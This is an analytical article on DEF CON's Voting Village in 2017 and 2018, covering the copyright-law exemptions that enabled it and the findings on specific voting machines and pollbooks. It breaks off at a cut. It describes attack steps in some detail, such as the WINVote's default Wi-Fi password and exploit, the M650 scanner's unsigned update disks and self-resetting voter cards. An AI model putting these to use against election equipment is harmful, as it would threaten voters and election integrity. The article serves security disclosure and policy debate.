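# DEF CON hacking villages for voting machines, cars, medical devices and aerospace systems

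## What a village is and why hacking the machines became legal

DEF CON is a hacker conference held every summer in Las Vegas. Jeff Moss, known there as The Dark Tangent, founded it in 1993, and about 25,000 people came in 2017 (Blaze, Braun and colleagues, 2017, *DEF CON 25 Voting Village Report*). Much of the conference happens in villages, which are volunteer-run areas, each devoted to one technology or skill, with its own organisers, equipment and rules. Cars, medical devices and aerospace systems each have a village, and US voting machines have had one since 2017. In these villages, people who do not work for the manufacturer can open up a product and try to make it do things it shouldn't.

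### How a village works

Moss first organised the Voting Machine Hacking Village, or Voting Village, with a small group from universities, consultancies and advocacy. The group included Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at the University of Pennsylvania; Harri Hursti, a Finnish programmer who had broken a Diebold voting machine for an HBO documentary; and Jake Braun, a former White House liaison at the Department of Homeland Security. They got more than 25 pieces of election equipment, mostly second-hand from sites such as eBay. The three largest US manufacturers, Dominion, ES&S and Hart, told the Copyright Office in 2018, citing a talk by Moss, that DEF CON had bought voting machines from an electronics recycler after a storm brought down the roof of the building where a county kept them. The insurer had written the machines off and passed them to the recycler.

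Anyone at the conference could sit down at a machine. In *New for DEF CON 25, Voting Machine Hacking Village*, a thread on the conference's forum, Dark Tangent announced that the village would be open from 10 am to 8 pm on Friday and Saturday and from 10 am to 3 pm on Sunday. Researchers introduced the equipment throughout the day to people who had never seen the inside of a voting machine. There were also talks on Friday, including one on the legal position of people who hack election equipment.

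Participants' notes went into a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the organisers published their report in September, about two months after the event. They handled one discovery more discreetly. When they found real voters' personal records on a used machine, they took the data off it and one of them set about informing the county.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the system's designers meant to prevent. An exploit is a working method, often a small program, for taking advantage of that flaw. For example, a machine that installs software updates without checking where they came from has a vulnerability, and a memory stick carrying a doctored update is an exploit for it. A weekend is often long enough to find a vulnerability but too short to build a reliable exploit, so "hacked at DEF CON" can mean either that someone found a flaw or that they built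 a working attack.

Coordinated disclosure means telling a product's maker about a flaw first and publishing it after a fix or an agreed period. This gives criminals less time to exploit the flaw before it is fixed, but a slow maker can leave customers using the product without knowing about the problem. Coordinated disclosure is harder in an open test, where anyone attending may examine the product without vetting by its maker, because reporters and strangers may see the flaw as it is found. In an invited test, the maker or a government agency chooses who takes part and on what terms, and can set rules for publication before testing begins.

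### The path of a vote

US election offices use an election management system, the central software that defines the ballots, loads the machines and later adds up the results. On election day, a poll worker looks up each voter in an electronic pollbook, a laptop or tablet that replaces the printed list of registered voters. Pollbooks don't count votes, but some models write to a card that the voter needs to start a voting machine.

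Many voters then fill in a paper ballot by hand. Others use a ballot-marking device, which prints their choices on a paper ballot. In either case, an optical scanner reads and counts the ballots. On a direct-recording electronic machine (DRE), the voter touches a screen and the machine records the vote in its own memory, often with no paper ballot. When the polls close, officials carry memory cards or cartridges to the central office, or in some places send the totals over a network, and the election management system combines the totals.

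The consequences of a flaw depend heavily on where along this path it sits. Corrupting a pollbook can cause queues and get voters turned away but can't alter a ballot already in the box, while an attacker who controls the election management system may be able to reach every machine loaded from it. Paper ballots also matter because officials can recount them by hand if they distrust the scanner, whereas a paperless DRE leaves only its own memory to check. Blaze and colleagues counted five states that still voted entirely on paperless equipment in 2017 (Delaware, Georgia, Louisiana, New Jersey and South Carolina) and nine more that did so in part.

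The Election Assistance Commission, an independent agency that Congress created in the Help America Vote Act of 2002, certifies this equipment at the federal level. It develops the standard, the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A manufacturer submits a system to an independent, federally accredited laboratory, which tests it against the guidelines. The Commission grants certification and can later withdraw it. The test reports are public. The guidelines are voluntary, but state and local officials normally insist on certified products and often add state tests.

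That outline comes from Dominion, ES&S and Hart, who were arguing at the time that the existing checks were ample and hackers had little to add. Their description of the checks is uncontroversial, but their conclusion is weaker, because a laboratory works through a written standard while a hacker looks for any way in.

The same companies said they distributed election systems only to state and local governments. An outsider therefore could not simply order a current model to test. The companies also licensed the software rather than selling it, and the licences generally prohibited reverse engineering (working out how a program functions by taking it apart) and any transfer to someone else.

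### The 2007 state reviews

Outsiders had examined voting machines before DEF CON did, but mostly by invitation. The best-known examples are California's Top-to-Bottom Review and Ohio's EVEREST study, both commissioned in 2007. Both states gave selected experts the equipment, its documentation and the human-readable source code of its programs. In return, the experts signed strict non-disclosure agreements and accepted significant restrictions on what they could try.

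With source code, a tester can read how a machine handles a memory card instead of guessing from its behaviour, and can find flaws that a weekend of testing without the code might never reveal. But Blaze and colleagues recount that people frequently doubted that technologists of ordinary skill could find and use the same vulnerabilities without this privileged access.

The 2017 village reversed nearly all of these terms. Participants had no source code, no manuals and often no proper tools, and they signed no non-disclosure agreement. They could also risk destroying a machine, which a state that needs its equipment back is unlikely to allow. But they had fewer kinds of equipment to test. The organisers took what they could get quickly, legally and cheaply, and that year it included no optical scanners or ballot-marking devices. They also had none of the central systems that set up elections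 and add up the results, because those systems were not generally on sale. The organisers acknowledged that the technical findings were not entirely new, and said their claim was about who could make such findings and how fast.

### The two laws that stood in the way

In 1998 Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which added section 1201 to US copyright law. Section 1201 makes it illegal to bypass a digital lock that guards a copyrighted work. Congress was concerned with copying, but the software in a voting machine, a car or a pacemaker is also copyrighted, and a password or encryption can count as the lock. A researcher who bypassed the password on a machine bought at auction could therefore break copyright law, despite owning the machine and pirating nothing.

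The statute has permanent exceptions for reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing, but all have conditions that researchers considered too strict to rely on. People may also petition every three years for temporary exemptions, through a process that Federal Register (2024) describes. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, takes evidence, consults an agency of the Commerce Department and makes a recommendation, and the Librarian of Congress adopts the final rule. Petitioners must show that the ban will more likely than not hamper lawful uses of a class of works over the next three years. Exemptions lapse after that period unless someone asks for renewal.

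The Librarian has no power to grant exceptions to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against breaking into computers. The Act makes it an offence to access a computer without permission, or in some circumstances to go beyond the permission given, and it also lets victims sue. A person who hacks a voting machine they own has much less to fear from the Act than a person who breaks into a county's live network.

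### The 2015 exemption

Three groups of petitioners asked for a security research exemption in the 2015 review. Academic researchers wanted one for software on every kind of device. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted one for vehicle software, and a coalition of patients and researchers wanted one for implanted medical devices. Carmakers, medical device companies and software trade groups opposed them. They argued that the permanent exceptions were enough, that manufacturers often authorised independent research anyway, and that publishing flaws would help criminals attack cars and implants.

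Federal agencies were also divided. The Department of Transportation, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration expressed significant reservations. Transportation officials worried that independent researchers might not understand how their work could affect a car's safety, or how hard a fix can be to carry out. The Commerce Department's agency supported a broad exemption and thought that a reminder to obey other laws would address the remaining concerns.

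The Register concluded that good-faith security research was probably fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed use of copyrighted works, and that the permanent exceptions were inadequate. She declined to cover all software, mentioning nuclear power plants and air traffic control as systems she did not want to include. Federal Register (2015) gives the rule as the Librarian adopted it, with these conditions:

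- The device was a consumer product, a voting machine, a motorised land vehicle, or an implanted medical device or its personal monitor. No patient could be using the medical device, then or later.
- The researcher had acquired it lawfully.
- The sole purpose was good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw.
- The work violated no other applicable law, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.
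- It took place in a controlled environment designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public.
- The researcher used the results primarily to make that class of device, or the people using it, safer, and did not handle them in a way that facilitated copyright infringement.

The exemption covered voting machines because the Register classed them with products for individual consumers. Dominion, ES&S and Hart later called this "a curious choice", since governments buy the machines and voters use them only under supervision. The companies also complained that she had consulted the regulators of cars and medical devices but, as far as they could tell, neither the Election Assistance Commission nor local election officials.

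The Librarian delayed the exemption for cars and medical devices by twelve months, to October 2016, so that their regulators could prepare. The exemption for voting machines took effect immediately, in October 2015, because the Register saw no public safety issue and nobody had offered another reason to wait. Little more than a year later, the Department of Homeland Security designated election systems as critical infrastructure.

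Opponents had also wanted the law to require researchers to tell the manufacturer first and allow time for a repair before publishing. The Register supported responsible disclosure in principle but found opinion too sharply divided to write a standard into a copyright rule. She substituted a condition that researchers use their results primarily to promote security or safety. Village participants could therefore keep the exemption without following coordinated disclosure, as long as they went public to make the devices safer.

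How much the Voting Village owed to the exemption is debatable. Blaze and colleagues credited it with making hardware easier to obtain for research. The manufacturers replied that picking a lock, noticing an open USB port or reading data that a county forgot to erase doesn't circumvent anything, and that the real obstacle for researchers was the scarcity of machines. They had a point about many of the individual findings. But a person who opens an unfamiliar machine cannot know in advance whether the next step will mean bypassing a password, and inviting thousands of people to try would have been reckless while bypassing one was unlawful.

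### How the rule has changed since

In the 2018 review, the computer scientists Ed Felten and Alex Halderman led the push for a wider exemption, asking the Copyright Office to remove the list of devices, the controlled-environment requirement and other conditions. They got much of what they asked for. TLPC's *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption*, an account by the University of Colorado law clinic that argued the researchers' case, records that the device list was removed and that the exemption now covered computer programs generally. This brought in aircraft and satellite software, and the parts of an election system beyond the voting machine. Researchers still needed a lawfully acquired device or, for someone else's computer or network, permission from its owner or operator.

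The Librarian also removed the word "controlled" from the description of the test environment. The security company Rapid7 (2018) reported that the aim was to end uncertainty about what counted as controlled and to make tests in live settings easier. The environment still had to be designed to avoid harm, which ruled out testing a moving car in traffic.

Until 2021, the exemption applied only to researchers who obeyed every other law. A researcher who broke an unrelated regulation, however obscure, lost the exemption and became liable under section 1201 as well as for the original offence. Rapid7 (2021) had focused its lobbying on this condition, and the Librarian replaced it with a warning that the exemption is no defence under other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A researcher who breaks into a county's server can therefore still face prosecution.

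Despite earlier opposition, nobody objected to renewing the exemption in 2024, and the petitioners cited professors' work on voting machines among their reasons for renewal, according to the Federal Register. That year the Copyright Office rejected a separate request to cover research into the trustworthiness of AI systems. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the Office did so because the problem lay outside section 1201.

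The U.S. Copyright Office's next review is under way. Its *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists good-faith security research among the exemptions that people asked to renew by the August 2026 deadline. According to the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Register announced on 28 October 2026 that she intends to recommend readopting every existing exemption except medical device repair, which met meaningful opposition and has to go through the full process again. Security research on medical devices falls under a separate exemption, which is on the list for renewal. The comment period for new and contested proposals runs from December 2026 to March 2027. If the Librarian follows the recommendation, the security research exemption will continue from October 2027 to October 2030.

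## The first Voting Village in 2017

The village opened on Friday 28 July 2017 and ran for three days. The organisers kept no exact count of visitors but estimated several thousand. Blaze and colleagues noted that many of those who stayed longest were aged 16 to 19, and that people who first touched a machine on Friday were teaching newcomers by Sunday.

News stories put the number of machines at about 30, but Blaze and colleagues list only five models. Four were paperless direct-recording electronic (DRE) voting machines: the AVS WINVote, the Premier AccuVote TSx, the ES&S iVotronic and the Sequoia AVC Edge. The fifth was an electronic pollbook, the Diebold ExpressPoll 5000. According to Silicon UK's *DefCon*, the organisers said all the machines except the WINVote were still in use.

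Blaze and colleagues considered the lack of central election systems an especially significant gap because evidence from 2016 suggested that Russian hackers had mainly targeted those systems and voter registration databases. To partly fill the gap, the training company CyberBit ran a simulated election office and network with support from the clerk's office of Cook County, Illinois. The simulation was meant to train officials, and the organisers published no findings from it. Many of the election officials who attended had never before had a chance to study the machines they were responsible for.

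### The WINVote attack

The WINVote was a Windows XP computer with a touchscreen, made by a company called Advanced Voting Solutions. Carsten Schürmann, an associate professor at the IT University of Copenhagen, took control of one from his laptop on the first day. The attack went roughly like this:

1. He joined the Wi-Fi network that the machine itself broadcast. The abstract of his later talk, in InfoconDB's *Lessons from Virginia* (2018), gives the password as "abcde", apparently the same on every WINVote.
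2. He used Wireshark, a common tool for inspecting network traffic, to find the machine's address.
3. He ran a ready-made exploit from Metasploit, a standard testing toolkit, against a Windows flaw that had been public since 2003. Nobody had patched the machine.
4. The exploit made him an administrator, so he could run programs, change votes in the database or switch the machine off.

Blaze and colleagues put the range of this attack at 150 to 300 feet, or more than 1,000 feet with a $50 antenna.

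An attacker inside the polling place could have used USB instead of Wi-Fi. The back of the machine had two uncovered USB ports within a voter's reach, and the privacy screen would have hidden anyone using them. Someone at the village bought a USB keyboard from an electronics shop and plugged it in. Pressing ctrl-alt-del then opened the Windows task manager, which let them start any program, including one on a memory stick in the second port. One participant estimated that an attacker would need only 15 seconds at the back of the machine.

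Published times for Schürmann's attack vary a lot. Blaze and colleagues wrote that it took minutes, while CBS News' *Hackers break into voting machines within 2 hours at Defcon* gives nearly an hour and a half. A journalist's tweet, reproduced in The Register's *It took DEF CON hackers minutes to pwn these US voting machines* (2017), gives "1:40" without specifying hours or minutes. Anderson (2017), in *DEFCON Hackers Found Many Holes in Voting Machines and Poll Systems*, reported that Schürmann got in before the organisers had finished their opening remarks. Most likely, the long times run from the opening of the village and the short ones from when he began on the machine, though none of these accounts confirms this. A visitor's tweet in Darrow's *How Hackers Broke Into U.S. Voting Machines in Less Than 2 Hours* (2017) gives 35 minutes but doesn't identify the machine. It may refer to a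 pollbook, since WhoWhatWhy reported that an attendee got into one in 40 minutes.

Kickbusch (2017) reported in *ITU-forskers hack af amerikansk valgmaskine skaber overskrifter verden over*, an article for Schürmann's own university, that Schürmann had hacked a WINVote before and already knew its weaknesses. Hursti wrongly told Anderson that Schürmann had no prior knowledge of the machine, and used this claim to rebut critics who thought such attacks too elaborate for the real world.

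Virginia already knew about them too. In 2015 its elections department asked the state's IT agency to examine the WINVote. Edgardo Cortés, who ran the department, recalled in *Congressional Election Security Task Force Testimony* (2017) that an agency employee with no experience of voting equipment manipulated a WINVote from an office down the hall. That is better evidence than Schürmann's attack that a person of ordinary skill could do it. The agency then published the passwords in a report, which the security researcher Jeremy Epstein summarised in Princeton CITP's *Decertifying the worst voting machine in the US*.

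Virginia stopped using the WINVote in 2015, though Blaze and colleagues give the year as 2014 in one place and 2015 in another. On 14 April 2015, the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (2015) recommended ending its use, and the State Board of Elections decertified it the same day. The manufacturer had gone out of business about five years earlier. By the time of the village, nobody was voting on a WINVote, and no company was left to repair it. AlterNet (2017) quoted a political scientist, Michael McDonald, who called the story clickbait about a machine from a few Virginia counties. But Cortés counted about 30 localities, with roughly a fifth of the state's precincts.

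It is unknown whether anyone ever used these flaws in an election. The Register reported an assurance that the machine would have detected and logged the intrusion, but Epstein had written that the WINVote kept no records that would reveal one. Schürmann later examined the drives of eight WINVotes from Virginia. TechTarget's *Irregularities discovered in WinVote voting machines* (2018) reported that he found irregularities, but The Parallax's *There’s more to election integrity than secure voting machines* described the results as inconclusive. An inconclusive result fits Epstein's account better than the assurance in The Register.

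### The Shelby County records

Josh Palmer, a security researcher, found voters' personal data with hardly any hacking. He pulled the memory card out of an ExpressPoll 5000, put it in a reader attached to his laptop and opened a very large file that had no password or encryption. The file dated from around 2008 and held the records of 654,517 voters in Shelby County, Tennessee, which includes Memphis.

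The records included names, home addresses, dates of birth and driver's licence numbers. A Gizmodo reporter who looked at some of them in the village also saw party affiliations and whether people had voted absentee. The organisers had believed the device was clean, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers find over 650,000 US voter records on voting machine*.

The organisers confiscated the card soon after Palmer's discovery, removed the data from the pollbooks in the room and began notifying the county. A consultant for the county's election commission told Gizmodo that the commission was looking into the matter and declined to say more. The organisers acted quickly and sensibly, but a reporter still saw some of the records, which is hard to prevent when anyone can walk in and open a device.

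Some of this information was never secret. The Shelby County Election Commission's *Voter List and Map Request Form* (2025) lets Tennessee residents buy a voter list with demographics and voting history for $40 if they certify that they will use it only for political purposes. Driver's licence numbers are more sensitive, and someone who buys a pollbook on eBay doesn't have to certify how they will use the data. Blaze and colleagues also pointed out that revealing a home address can endanger a judge, a police officer or a victim of domestic violence.

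The fault lay partly with the seller, who hadn't wiped the pollbook, and partly with the design. Palmer blamed ES&S, which Gizmodo named as the manufacturer, for leaving the file unencrypted. Nobody knows how many similar devices are in circulation, because no formal audit checks whether officials wipe them. Hursti told Michigan Public (2022) that the sellers of used machines are mostly governments and electronics recyclers. In 2018, Boing Boing's *You can buy used voting machines on eBay, complete with election data* described another case, in which the researcher Brian Varner bought voting machines online and found candidates, precincts and vote counts on the drives. The cases still had the government's property labels on them.

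Palmer also said that someone who got access to the card before an election could disrupt the vote by marking voters as having already voted absentee. Poll workers would then turn those people away. He said he could write a program to do this in seconds.

### The other machines

Participants did much less to the three DREs that were still in use.

On the **AccuVote TSx**, one participant found a chip that was socketed rather than soldered to the board. Removing it disabled the machine completely. A saboteur could stop voting in selected precincts this way, but would have to open each case, remove the chip and close the case unnoticed. Another participant found a configuration file that seemed to contain user names and passwords, and suspected he could change it through the machine's serial port. Tests after the conference confirmed that the port still gave access to the start-up console.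 A group worked on a factory test connector that was still active and offered a way into the processor. The processor was too old for common debugging tools, so the group had to find an older tool before they could map the connector's pins.

The **iVotronic** relies on a cartridge about the size of a deck of cards, which poll workers use to start each voter's session and later to collect the totals. On the green supervisor cartridges, the manufacturer seemed to have deliberately blown fuses inside the chips to stop anyone reading out the software, and this worked. The red cartridges, which carry the vote totals, lacked that protection. Kris Hardy and his colleagues copied the software from one chip and converted it into readable code, but the village closed before they could study it properly. An attacker might alter this software or swap in a doctored cartridge, though nobody at the village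 made one.

The **AVC Edge** attracted the least interest. Two members of a University of Houston security club found that it ran an operating system from 1989. They searched the raw data for readable text, saw the candidates' names and worked out that the machine came from precinct 24 in Washington, DC. They couldn't interpret the rest in the time available, and a copy of the system failed to start on another computer. Another participant saw signs of a very weak cipher but did not confirm it. Blaze and colleagues called these observations features more than findings.

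The **ExpressPoll 5000** was easier to break into. Its default user name and password could be found through Google, the election data could be reached with just a screwdriver, and the device accepted a new operating system without checking its source. Participants edited a file of election settings and got the pollbook to load it, but this stopped the unit from working. They were confident they could have made a working change with more time.

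Other attempts on the pollbook failed. Flooding its database slowed it but didn't crash it, and nobody managed to connect to it over the network. Participants also wondered whether changing an identifier on a voter's smart card would make the voting machine silently discard that person's vote, but they had no card writer to test this. If confirmed, it would have been the most serious of the three findings, because an attack on the pollbook could then have affected the vote count.

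The written findings seem to conflict with Anderson's article, which says a group broke into a pollbook wirelessly on the first morning. Hursti told Anderson that the group had known nothing about the system beforehand and had needed only hours, whereas the same system had taken him two weeks in 2007. The report that Hursti co-wrote describes no wireless break-in and says the network connection was well protected. WhoWhatWhy named an ExpressPoll 4000, which is not on the published equipment list, so Anderson's article may concern a different model. If both describe the same model, the report deserves more trust than a news article written just after the event.

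### Was every machine breached?

In their summary, Blaze and colleagues wrote that every piece of equipment "was effectively breached in some manner". SC Magazine's *Coalition formed to shore up voting tech* repeated the claim but left out "in some manner", an important qualification because Blaze and colleagues defined a breach broadly. They counted anything that undermined a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning the secrecy or correctness of its data or its ability to work. By that standard, pulling a chip out of the AccuVote and reading old candidates' names off the AVC Edge both count as breaches.

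The claim is therefore defensible, but it suggests more than the village achieved. Participants gained full control of one voting machine, which Virginia had scrapped two years earlier. They changed settings on a pollbook and broke it. They did not show that they could alter a vote on any of the three DREs still in use.

That doesn't make those machines secure. Participants mostly ran out of time or lacked a tool, and a serious attacker would have months and a budget. Blaze and colleagues make this argument, and it is a good one, but it is an inference about what someone else could do. For these three models, the earlier expert studies are stronger evidence than the Voting Village, because their researchers had the source code.

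Claims about new discoveries are also hard to check. Anderson reported at least 18 new vulnerabilities, which the organisers were still verifying, but the published report gives no total. Blaze said in SC Media's *Election tech hacked within hours at DEF CON Voting Village* that within an hour and a half people were finding things he and other experts had missed in ten years.

The organisers wanted to change policy, and raising public awareness was one of their stated goals. The foreword is by Douglas Lute, a former US ambassador to NATO who by then worked at Cambridge Global Advisors, the consulting firm Braun ran. It reads like a call to arms. The technical pages are much more careful and record failures as well as successes.

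### Foreign-made parts

Participants who opened the machines found foreign components, including hardware developed in China. In their report, Blaze and colleagues argued that a hostile government could plant malicious software in such a chip during manufacture and so compromise a whole model of voting machine before any county bought it. They used this to dispute the common argument that US elections are protected because thousands of jurisdictions with different equipment are too scattered to attack together. They wrote that a state such as Russia could breach vast parts of the system "remotely, all at once".

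The only evidence from the village was the origin of the parts. The report describes no implant in any machine, and it concedes that foreign components were expected because so many commercial computers contain them.

To steal an election through a foreign-made chip, an attacker also has to know which parts will end up in voting machines and get malicious code into them without the manufacturer or the test laboratory noticing. The code then has to shift votes correctly on ballots that officials will not design until years later. Doing this "remotely" also requires a way to reach the machines after delivery. Blaze and colleagues answer that many machines contain networking hardware, and that all of them load ballot files from ordinary computers by memory card or USB stick. That is a real route, but it works just as well against a machine built entirely in the United States.

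The same chapter contains a stronger example. According to a leaked US intelligence report, Russian military intelligence sent deceptive emails to staff at a company that supplied voter registration systems, got into at least one account, and used it to target about 120 state and local election officials. The attackers went through a supplier's email and didn't need to tamper with a chip. It was reasonable to worry about supply-chain attacks on elections in 2017, but the village itself added very little evidence for that worry.

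### Virginia drops its paperless machines

On 8 September 2017, less than six weeks after the village closed, Virginia's State Board of Elections voted unanimously to decertify every DRE in the state immediately, 59 days before the November election.

The board's decision rested partly on DEF CON. The press release didn't mention the conference, but the elections department's memo to the board named the Voting Machine Hacking Village. According to the passages quoted in Election Academy's *Virginia Decertifies DRE Machines* (2017), hackers had reportedly broken into several types of DRE, including some used in Virginia, and one report had given the password for a machine that the state still used. Cortés told the congressional task force that when he heard about the password, he knew he had to act before the election.

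His department asked the state's IT agency to test the remaining models. Both the Virginia Information Technologies Agency's *Fighting Election Fraud* (2018) and *State Board of Elections Decertifies DRE Voting Machines*, a notice from the counties' association VACo, trace this review to the news from Las Vegas. The state had no power to demand machines for testing, so it borrowed them from localities. It couldn't get the Hart eSlate, which Hart refused to supply. The agency found "material risks to the integrity or availability of the election process" in every device it analysed. Its full report stayed confidential because other states used the same equipment.

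Cortés's department also asked the agency whether it would vouch for the machines' results if someone disputed them after the election. The agency would not do so without qualification. Since the machines left no paper to recount, officials would have had little other evidence to support the results.

Virginia was already phasing out DREs before the first Voting Village. It had banned new purchases in 2007, and a 2016 law required localities to stop using the machines by July 2020. The legislature had refused the governor's request for $28 million to replace them sooner. By September 2017, 22 localities still had DREs, covering 140 of the state's 2,439 precincts and about 190,000 voters. DEF CON brought their removal forward by nearly three years.

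It had this effect partly through the kind of disclosure that manufacturers fear. An attendee published a working password for machines that Virginians were due to vote on that autumn, and there is no sign that the attendee warned the state first. The disclosure made the machines easier to attack and also made it much harder to justify keeping them.

The localities, which Cortés described as generally the poorer and more rural ones, paid for the new equipment. Five bought it and seventeen rented it, and all of them had it two weeks before the election. Virginia has kept the ban, and the Virginia Department of Elections' *2025 Certification of Election Security Procedures* (2025) confirms that every ballot in its state elections is now on paper.

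## The 2018 and 2019 Voting Villages: a ballot scanner, a children's exercise and new ballot-marking devices

The organisers returned in August 2018, three months before the midterm elections, with more than 30 pieces of equipment. They had sent thousands of invitations to election officials and made 2,500 phone calls. *DEF CON 26 Voting Village* (Blaze, Braun and colleagues, 2018) records that more than 100 officials came. The village still had no election management system, but it now had an optical scanner that participants could take apart. A second scanner was for display only, because the official who had lent it needed it back for the November election.

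### The M650 and its update disk

The scanner was the M650, made by ES&S. Staff in a county's central office feed it batches of ballots that may come from many precincts. It scans more than 300 ballots a minute, according to *Researchers*, an Associated Press story (Bajak, 2018).

The M650 has a drive for Zip disks, a removable disk format from the 1990s. Aviv, Černý and colleagues explain in *Security Evaluation of ES&S Voting Machines and Election Management System* that staff use these disks to install new software, to carry the totals back to the election management system, and to load the ballot definition, which matches each oval to a candidate. A disk that staff insert to load a ballot definition or collect totals can therefore also install software.

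Each time the M650 starts, it runs a short script that looks for an update:

1. The script checks whether the disk contains three files with particular names.
2. It compares the version number on the disk with the installed one. Any difference will do, so an older version passes too.
3. It runs the installer on the disk, with full control of the machine.

None of these steps establishes who made the disk. In a safer design, the manufacturer would sign each update with a secret key, and the scanner would refuse any update whose signature didn't match. The M650 checks no signature and requires no password, so anyone who knows the three file names can write an update for it. Blaze and colleagues withheld the names, noting that they were common English words and easy to guess, but seem to have printed one by accident two pages later.

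The most direct attack is to put a doctored disk into the scanner and restart it. Ohio's EVEREST reviewers had already done this in 2007, loading their own harmless software, which took over the display. McDaniel, Butler and colleagues (2007), in *EVEREST Evaluation and Validation of Election-Related Equipment Standards and Testing*, estimated that an attacker would need about three minutes of unmonitored access, and added that malicious software could make the scanner appear to work normally and accept later updates while ignoring them.

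Those three minutes don't include the preparation. An attacker who can't guess the file names has to copy a genuine update disk or spend a long time examining a scanner. But the names are the same across M650s, so the attacker can examine a second-hand one at home.

Participants also found a way into the M650 that doesn't require a disk. One of them picked the lock on the back of the machine in under a minute. With a $10 adapter, they could then connect a laptop to the main circuit board and log in with full control and no password. They estimated that someone could pick the lock, attach a small wireless device to that connection and lock the case again in one to two minutes.

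An attacker can also rely on county staff to carry a malicious update to the scanner. McDaniel and colleagues pointed out that a compromised election management system could add one to the ballot-definition disks it writes. Blaze and colleagues described an attacker selling counties used Zip disks that already contain the update. Manufacturers no longer make Zip disks, so counties often have to buy used ones. Windows would hide the update file from view, and an ordinary delete command would leave it in place. Only reformatting the disk on a clean computer would reliably remove it. Nobody tried this attack, and the seller would need some luck to reach a county that still used the M650.

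The M650 scans 300 ballots a minute, so one corrupted machine could miscount 18,000 an hour, and in a small county it might count most of the vote. Ohio counties used it mainly for mailed absentee ballots. ES&S told Bajak that 270 were still in use nationwide.

The attack leaves the paper ballots intact, because voters mark them before they reach the scanner. But it still succeeds if officials accept the scanner's total without checking it by hand.

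### Could one scanner decide a presidential election?

Blaze and colleagues wrote that hacking just one M650 could let an attacker "flip the Electoral College", the state electors who formally choose the president. Braun told Bajak that this could happen if the scanner was in a swing-state county.

For this to work, a single state has to decide the election by a margin small enough for one county's ballots to overturn. Florida decided the 2000 election by 537 votes, and an M650 reads that many ballots in under two minutes. In 2016, one scanner would probably not have been enough, because Hillary Clinton lost Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania by roughly 10,000 to 45,000 votes each and would have needed all three. Only Pennsylvania is on the organisers' 2018 list of states that used the M650.

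The attack also works only if nobody checks the paper ballots. A large shift in one county would look odd compared with neighbouring counties and past results. A small shift would change the outcome only in a very close state, where a recount is most likely. That recount would have to be done by hand or on a different machine, because the corrupted scanner would repeat its error.

The Electoral College claim could therefore be true in a year like 2000, if officials never look closely at the ballots. But it is misleading about what the village achieved, because Blaze and colleagues do not report that anyone changed an election result on an M650, even in a mock election.

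They also wrote in their summary that the M650 could "be remotely hacked via a network attack", but their technical pages don't support this. The scanner has a network port for sending totals to the election management system, and its networking software shares code with a program that has known memory flaws. Researchers tried to trigger those flaws and failed. If a county connects several M650s to one network, malicious software on one might spread to the others, but someone first has to get it onto a machine by disk or cable.

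News reports also differ on how many states used the scanner. The Washington Times (2018) quoted the report as saying that 26 states and the District of Columbia currently used it, while Bajak's story of the same day gives 23. The final version of the report also gives 23 and lists them. CyberScoop's *DEF CON report finds decade-old flaw in widely used ballot-counting machine* gives the higher figure as the total for 2016. The organisers most likely started with 2016 data and updated it around the day of release.

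The update flaw was already known. Hursti and Blaze had both worked on the EVEREST study, and Bajak credits Hursti with finding the flaw then. The village showed that it was still there eleven years later, in a model that states were about to use in the midterms. This supports the organisers' complaint that manufacturers leave known flaws unfixed, and it is a stronger point than the one about the Electoral College. ES&S replied that it had stopped making the M650 in 2008 and that the machine was safe with proper physical controls. The company's spokesperson did not answer when TechTarget asked whether it had patched the flaws.

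### Other findings in 2018

Participants got further with the AVC Edge than they had in 2017, when they found little more than old candidates' names. They opened the case with ordinary screwdrivers and swapped the removable storage for storage that held different software, which the machine accepted. Because the AVC Edge is a DRE, the new software would control both the record of the votes and the count.

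A video by Rachel Tobac, a specialist in social engineering (tricking people into giving access), drew more than 2 million views. It showed how to pull the card reader out of an AccuVote TSx by hand. If someone then unplugs the reader's cable and restarts the machine, the settings menu opens without authorisation. Blaze and colleagues thought this could disrupt an election but, as far as anyone then knew, could not change votes. In their summary, they wrote that hackers could take two minutes to break into a machine used in 18 states, while a voter takes six minutes to vote. They appear to mean the same trick, but a reader could easily conclude that two minutes were enough to change votes.

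Researchers found a more serious problem with the smart cards that voters insert to start the AccuVote TSx and similar machines. Normally a poll worker must reactivate a card before it can be used again. Participants programmed a card that reset itself, so one voter could cast any number of ballots. The machines accepted a default card password that the EVEREST reviewers had published in 2007. Officials could detect the fraud by comparing the number of votes with the number of people who signed in, but on a paperless machine they could not tell which votes were false.

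Two researchers from Free & Fair, which builds open-source election systems, attacked ballots sent by email. In about two hours, they wrote a mail server filter that swapped two ovals in the image of a ballot before delivering it. More than 30 states let some voters, mostly those overseas or in the military, return ballots by email. Election officials never receive the paper the voter marked, so they would have only the altered image to recount.

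Schürmann and others also continued their study of the old WINVote drives from Virginia. On four of the eight machines they found the same Chinese-language pop song, along with software for copying music from CDs. An engineer most likely left them there while preparing the software for delivery. More worryingly, a log on at least one machine showed that it had sent an entire election database, unencrypted, over the internet to a server belonging to a company in Calgary. The investigators did not know why. The data wasn't confidential, but connecting an unpatched Windows XP voting machine to the internet exposed it to attack.

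### The simulated election office

Nobody was able to steal or change the voter records in the village's simulated election office. CyberBit's simulation, which had also been at the village in 2017, gave participants unlimited time to attack an imitation county network with a web application, several firewalls and a voter database. Several people got past the web application, but none got through the last firewall to reach the records.

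Blaze and colleagues urged caution because the organisers had strengthened the defences with Israeli military software and participants could use only the tools in Kali Linux, a free collection of hacking programs. A real attacker could use other tools and try to trick an employee into giving up a password. The result still suggests that a well-defended network can hold off capable people for a weekend. Most county offices probably did not have defences like these, though the exercise didn't measure how many did.

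The organisers deserve credit for publishing this, but they put it in the chapter on equipment and left it out of their summary, which lists the successful attacks.

### The children and the election websites

The best-known story from 2018 involved mock-ups of the websites where states publish election-night results. The Voting Village and r00tz Asylum, a DEF CON village for children, set them up together.

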